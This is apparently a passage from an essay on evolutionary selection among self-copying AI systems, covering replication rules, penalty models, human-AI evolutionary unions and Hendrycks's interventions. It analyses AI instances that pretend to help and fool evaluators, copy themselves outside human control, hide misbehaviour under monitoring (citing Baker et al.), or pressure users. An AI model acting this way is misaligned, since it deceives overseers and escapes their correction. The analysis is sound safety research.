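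The preamble to the EU's 2024 AI Act lists models that copy themselves among the risks that deserve attention. The Act's binding articles require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents, but they set no limit on copying. Companies that sign a voluntary 2025 code of practice, which helps them comply with the Act, agree to consider a model's ability to replicate itself when they assess risks. They also agree to report serious security breaches, including a model copying out its own weights, within five days of learning of them. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models that evade their developers' control but does not mention self-replication.

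Developers have instead relaxed their own rules on autonomous replication. Google DeepMind's first safety framework, from May 2024, set a threshold for a model that could rent hardware and run more copies of itself. The next version, from February 2025, dropped it. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its threshold for autonomous replication with a checkpoint that only prompts further evaluation. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lists autonomous replication as a subject for further research.

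A rule affects selection only if it changes which systems get copied. A risk assessment does this if it stops or delays a release, and an incident report does if it leads someone to remove the escaped copies. Rana and Singh add that current frameworks can miss the point at which a model occasionally updated by its developer becomes a population of agents that persist, change and compete.

### Penalties that are too weak or too strong

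People could restrict the copying of systems they judge unhelpful instead of controlling every copy. For instance, they could refuse to deploy those systems or withhold computing power from them. In Lo and Zhao's model, an instance with a 30% penalty leaves 30% fewer copies. Their comparison of four inherited types of behaviour leaves out shared failures and rewards.

The table shows how many copies each of four types of AI instance leaves, compared with an unhelpful instance that faces no penalty. The first type does nothing for people and risks a penalty. The second helps people, which reduces its copies by 10%. The third pretends to help, which reduces its copies by 15% but always fools the evaluators. The fourth copies itself through channels that people don't control, and the effort this takes reduces its copies by 20%. Evaluators misjudge one in ten instances of both the helpful and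 unhelpful types.

| Penalty | Unhelpful | Helpful | Pretends to help | Avoids human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

A penalty of 10% is too weak to favor helpful instances. Evaluators miss one unhelpful instance in ten, so unhelpful instances lose only 9% of their copies on average. Helpful instances lose 10% by helping and about 1% more through unfair penalties.

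A 90% penalty nearly eliminates openly unhelpful instances, but it also applies to helpful instances that evaluators misjudge. Helpful instances then lose 9% of their remaining copies to these mistakes, so they leave fewer copies than instances that pretend to be helpful. In this example, helpful instances leave the most copies only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%.

With c for the share of copies lost by helping, e for the error rate, and a for the share lost by pretending or by avoiding control, whichever is smaller, the limits are

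lower limit = c / (1 − 2e + c × e)

upper limit = (a − c) / [e × (1 − c)]

Strong penalties fail in this model because evaluators misjudge some helpful systems. With the other numbers unchanged, more accurate evaluation means that both weaker and stronger penalties can work. If the error rate is below about 5.6%, no penalty is too strong.

| Error rate | Penalties at which helping wins |
|---|---|
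| 0% | Above 10% |
| 5% | Above 11% |
| 10% | 12% to 56% |
| 20% | 16% to 28% |
| 28% or more | None |

The range of penalties that favour helping exists only if pretending to help reduces a system's copies more than helping does. Lo and Zhao assume this in their example, but it may often be false. A system that behaves well only when it recognises a test might lose 2% of its copies. It would then leave 0.98, while a helpful system could leave at most 0.90, so no penalty would favour helping. People would first have to make pretending harder, for example with tests that look exactly like ordinary use.

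There is some evidence that pressure against misbehaviour can lead AI models to hide it. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in the intermediate steps they write before answering. Under strong training pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour and continued it. This happened during training, without any competition between lineages.

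Selection alone can lead self-copying programs to behave differently under test. Lehman and colleagues describe a researcher who wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested mutants in a separate environment and removed those that had become faster. Organisms then evolved that stopped copying themselves during the test and copied quickly outside it. This weakens Boudry and Friederich's argument that a system must already be selfish before it would pretend, because the organisms had no intentions and no understanding of the test.

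Pretending would spread slowly in Lo and Zhao's example. With a 90% penalty, instances that pretend leave 3.8% more copies per cycle than helpful ones. If they started at one for every thousand helpful instances, they would need about 190 cycles to become equally common, or about 46 years at three months per cycle. If an operator copied the most successful agents every day, they would need about six months.

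People may also lose the ability to impose penalties. Lo and Zhao suppose that staying able to work without AI puts people at a 30% disadvantage in ordinary times but protects them when AI fails. As with helpfulness as insurance, selection favours this ability in a share of people equal to the probability of a failure divided by the disadvantage. If AI fails in one cycle out of 500 and a human generation lasts 50 cycles, the chance of at least one failure per generation is about 9.5%. The share of people favoured to stay able to work without AI is then 9.5/30, or about 32%.

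If a fully independent population could impose a 50% penalty, this one could impose only 16%. If helping lowers an AI system's copying by 20%, that penalty is too small to make helping worthwhile. Everyone would stay independent if failures were five times as frequent. More reliable AI could therefore weaken human control, although this again assumes that habits change only over generations. Institutions can preserve skills more directly. For example, airline pilots practise flying by hand even though autopilots do most of the flying.

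### How long the effects last

Penalties stop working on a lineage when its developer releases the weights, when copies escape, or when governments and companies stop enforcing them. After that, selection depends on how people treat AI systems without those penalties. If people support helpful and unhelpful instances equally, helping only reduces an instance's copying. In Lo and Zhao's example, helping lowers copying by 5% each AI cycle, and there are 50 cycles per human generation. The ratio of helpful instances to instances that never help therefore falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of its starting value in one human generation.

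The 8% is a ratio between two types, so the helpful share of the population can be much higher. If both types were equally common when control ended, about 7% of instances would be helpful one generation later. But if 99% were helpful at first, that share would fall to 88% after one generation, 37% after two and 4% after three, so a survey after the first generation would miss most of the decline.

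The ratio also depends on the number of cycles per human generation. It would fall to 28% of its starting value with 25 cycles and to 0.2% with 120.

The adjustment times of 12 to 45 human generations described earlier come from simulations with different conditions. In these simulations, people still restored helpful instances more often after a failure, so selection favoured lineages in which 20% to 48% of instances helped over lineages in which none did. The simulations began with 101 types that ranged from never helping to always helping. As the population approached its final level, the remaining types had similar growth rates, so the last part of the change was slow.

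Selection cannot favour a type that no longer exists. If human control eliminated every type that never helped people, selection could make the population only as unhelpful as the least helpful type left. But new types are easy to make, because anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, and an agent that rewrites its own instructions can change without a developer's involvement.

Rewards for helpfulness therefore work best if they begin before control ends. In the fast example, if helpful and unhelpful instances started in equal numbers, a delay of one human generation would leave 13 unhelpful instances for every helpful one. Well-targeted rewards could still reverse the decline of helpful lineages, but those lineages would have to grow back from a small minority.

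### Linking human and AI reproduction

AI might have a more lasting reason to help people if it could reproduce only when people did. The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* that growing interdependence could turn people and AI into a single unit that natural selection acts on, though they don't propose this as a safety measure.

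According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), people in a union of humans and AI could provide reproduction and energy, while AI handled information. Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of such a union in AI's influence on people's choice of partners, their careers and their access to education. People also increasingly rely on AI for memory and decisions, which could make it hard for them to manage without it.

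Dependence alone would not make people and AI one evolutionary individual. A person may be unable to work without a certain AI model, but their children may use a different one. According to *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026), each child would have to receive an AI system with settings or accumulated information from the parents' systems. The combinations of person and AI would also have to differ in ways that their descendants inherited and that affected how many descendants they left.

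Children could inherit AI systems from their parents without the AI becoming part of anyone's genes. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* gives a simple example in which social institutions make sure that each child gets an AI system derived from those of its parents. There would be no such inheritance if all children got the same new model from a company.

Like a parasite with purely vertical transmission, an AI system that could spread only to its users' children would lose descendants by harming the family. But selection would favour systems whose users had many surviving descendants, whether or not those people lived well. For example, a system could spread by pressuring its users into having more children, while making their lives worse.

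#### How a transition might begin

Most known transitions joined lineages that had once reproduced separately. For example, the mitochondria that supply our cells with energy descend from free-living bacteria. Rainey calls a transition *autogenic* if the new component arises within the lineage that later incorporates it. AI could be such a component because people made it. Rainey worries that people might overlook such a transition because they would still see AI as a tool.

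A component that arises within an organism or group can also come to harm it. Some cancers of dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish began as an animal's own cells and now spread from one animal to another. But in experiments with microbes, mutant cells that exploited a group could help found new groups, and so became part of the group's life cycle.

Rainey describes three routes for AI. Systems that last without reproducing, as today's large models roughly do, could change which people have the most children, but would not produce joint descendants with them. AI lineages that copied themselves could form partnerships with people, as two symbiotic species do. Families could hand down AI systems directly, which he considers the clearest case of an autogenic transition.

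Businesses may offer an easier starting point. They differ and compete, but seldom produce new businesses that closely resemble them. If an AI system contained a company's routines, knowledge and training methods, someone could copy the system to a new location, where the AI would recruit new staff. Competition would favour companies whose AI produced the most successful offshoots. Rainey expects such companies to tend to select and keep people who complied with the AI's routines.

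#### Objections

Franchises already copy their manuals, training and routines to new locations, but staff and franchise owners can leave and work elsewhere. An AI system that stored the routines would make copying easier, but that alone would not stop people from leaving. A single evolutionary individual would emerge only if the success of the people and the AI became much harder to separate.

Selection on families would also be slow. Suppose people with one kind of inherited AI had 10% more children than everyone else. If they made up 1% of the population at first, they would need about 48 generations, or 1,200 years, to reach half. Companies replace their models every year or so, so a family's AI would have to keep its inherited features through hundreds of replacements.

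The link between AI and human reproduction would also break if the AI could spread to unrelated users, as horizontally transmitted parasites spread to unrelated hosts. To prevent this, people would need nearly the complete control over copying that Müller and colleagues call for. With that control, they could select helpful AI directly and would have little need for the link.

Even a successful union between humans and AI could be bad for people. When two microbes formed the ancestor of complex cells, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could likewise become essential but subordinate, even though they made the AI.

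The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology quotes Hochberg as saying that such a change would not necessarily be threatening, because earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. But stability is a poor standard for judging what happens to people. Unlike bacteria, they can mind losing their independence, and their interests can go unmet in a stable society.

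### Hendrycks's interventions

Hendrycks proposes carefully designing AI agents' motivations, constraining their actions, and building institutions that encourage cooperation. In the Price equation, each of these could affect how a trait changes in a different way.

Good motivations make a lineage helpful at the start. They last if copies keep them and if they don't reduce the number of copies. Suppose helpful agents leave 5% fewer copies than unhelpful ones, as in the example of how alignment fades. To keep the unhelpful share from growing, developers would have to find and correct at least one in twenty unhelpful agents every cycle. In the equation, these corrections change the Δz term, the difference between an agent and its copies.

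Constraints would have to reduce the number of copies a system gains by behaving harmfully. They face the difficulties that Lo and Zhao describe for penalties, because if evaluators apply a constraint badly, it can favour systems that hide what they do. A company that constrains only its own AI may also lose business to less careful competitors.

Institutions would have to change the competition between companies. If a safety measure makes a company's AI leave 10% fewer copies per cycle, a company that adopts it alone will have less than half as many copies as an otherwise equal rival after seven cycles. If every company adopts it, none falls behind, but each has a reason to cheat. If cheating brings 10% more copies and inspectors catch half of the companies that cheat, the penalty has to remove more than 18% of a caught company's copies to make cheating unprofitable.

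Hendrycks warns that cooperation among AI systems might leave people out. Animals often help relatives, and AI systems might similarly favour others like themselves. Reciprocity requires each side to have something the other needs. To support cooperation with people, institutions would therefore have to maintain human control over some of the resources that AI lineages need, and give them to systems that had actually helped people.
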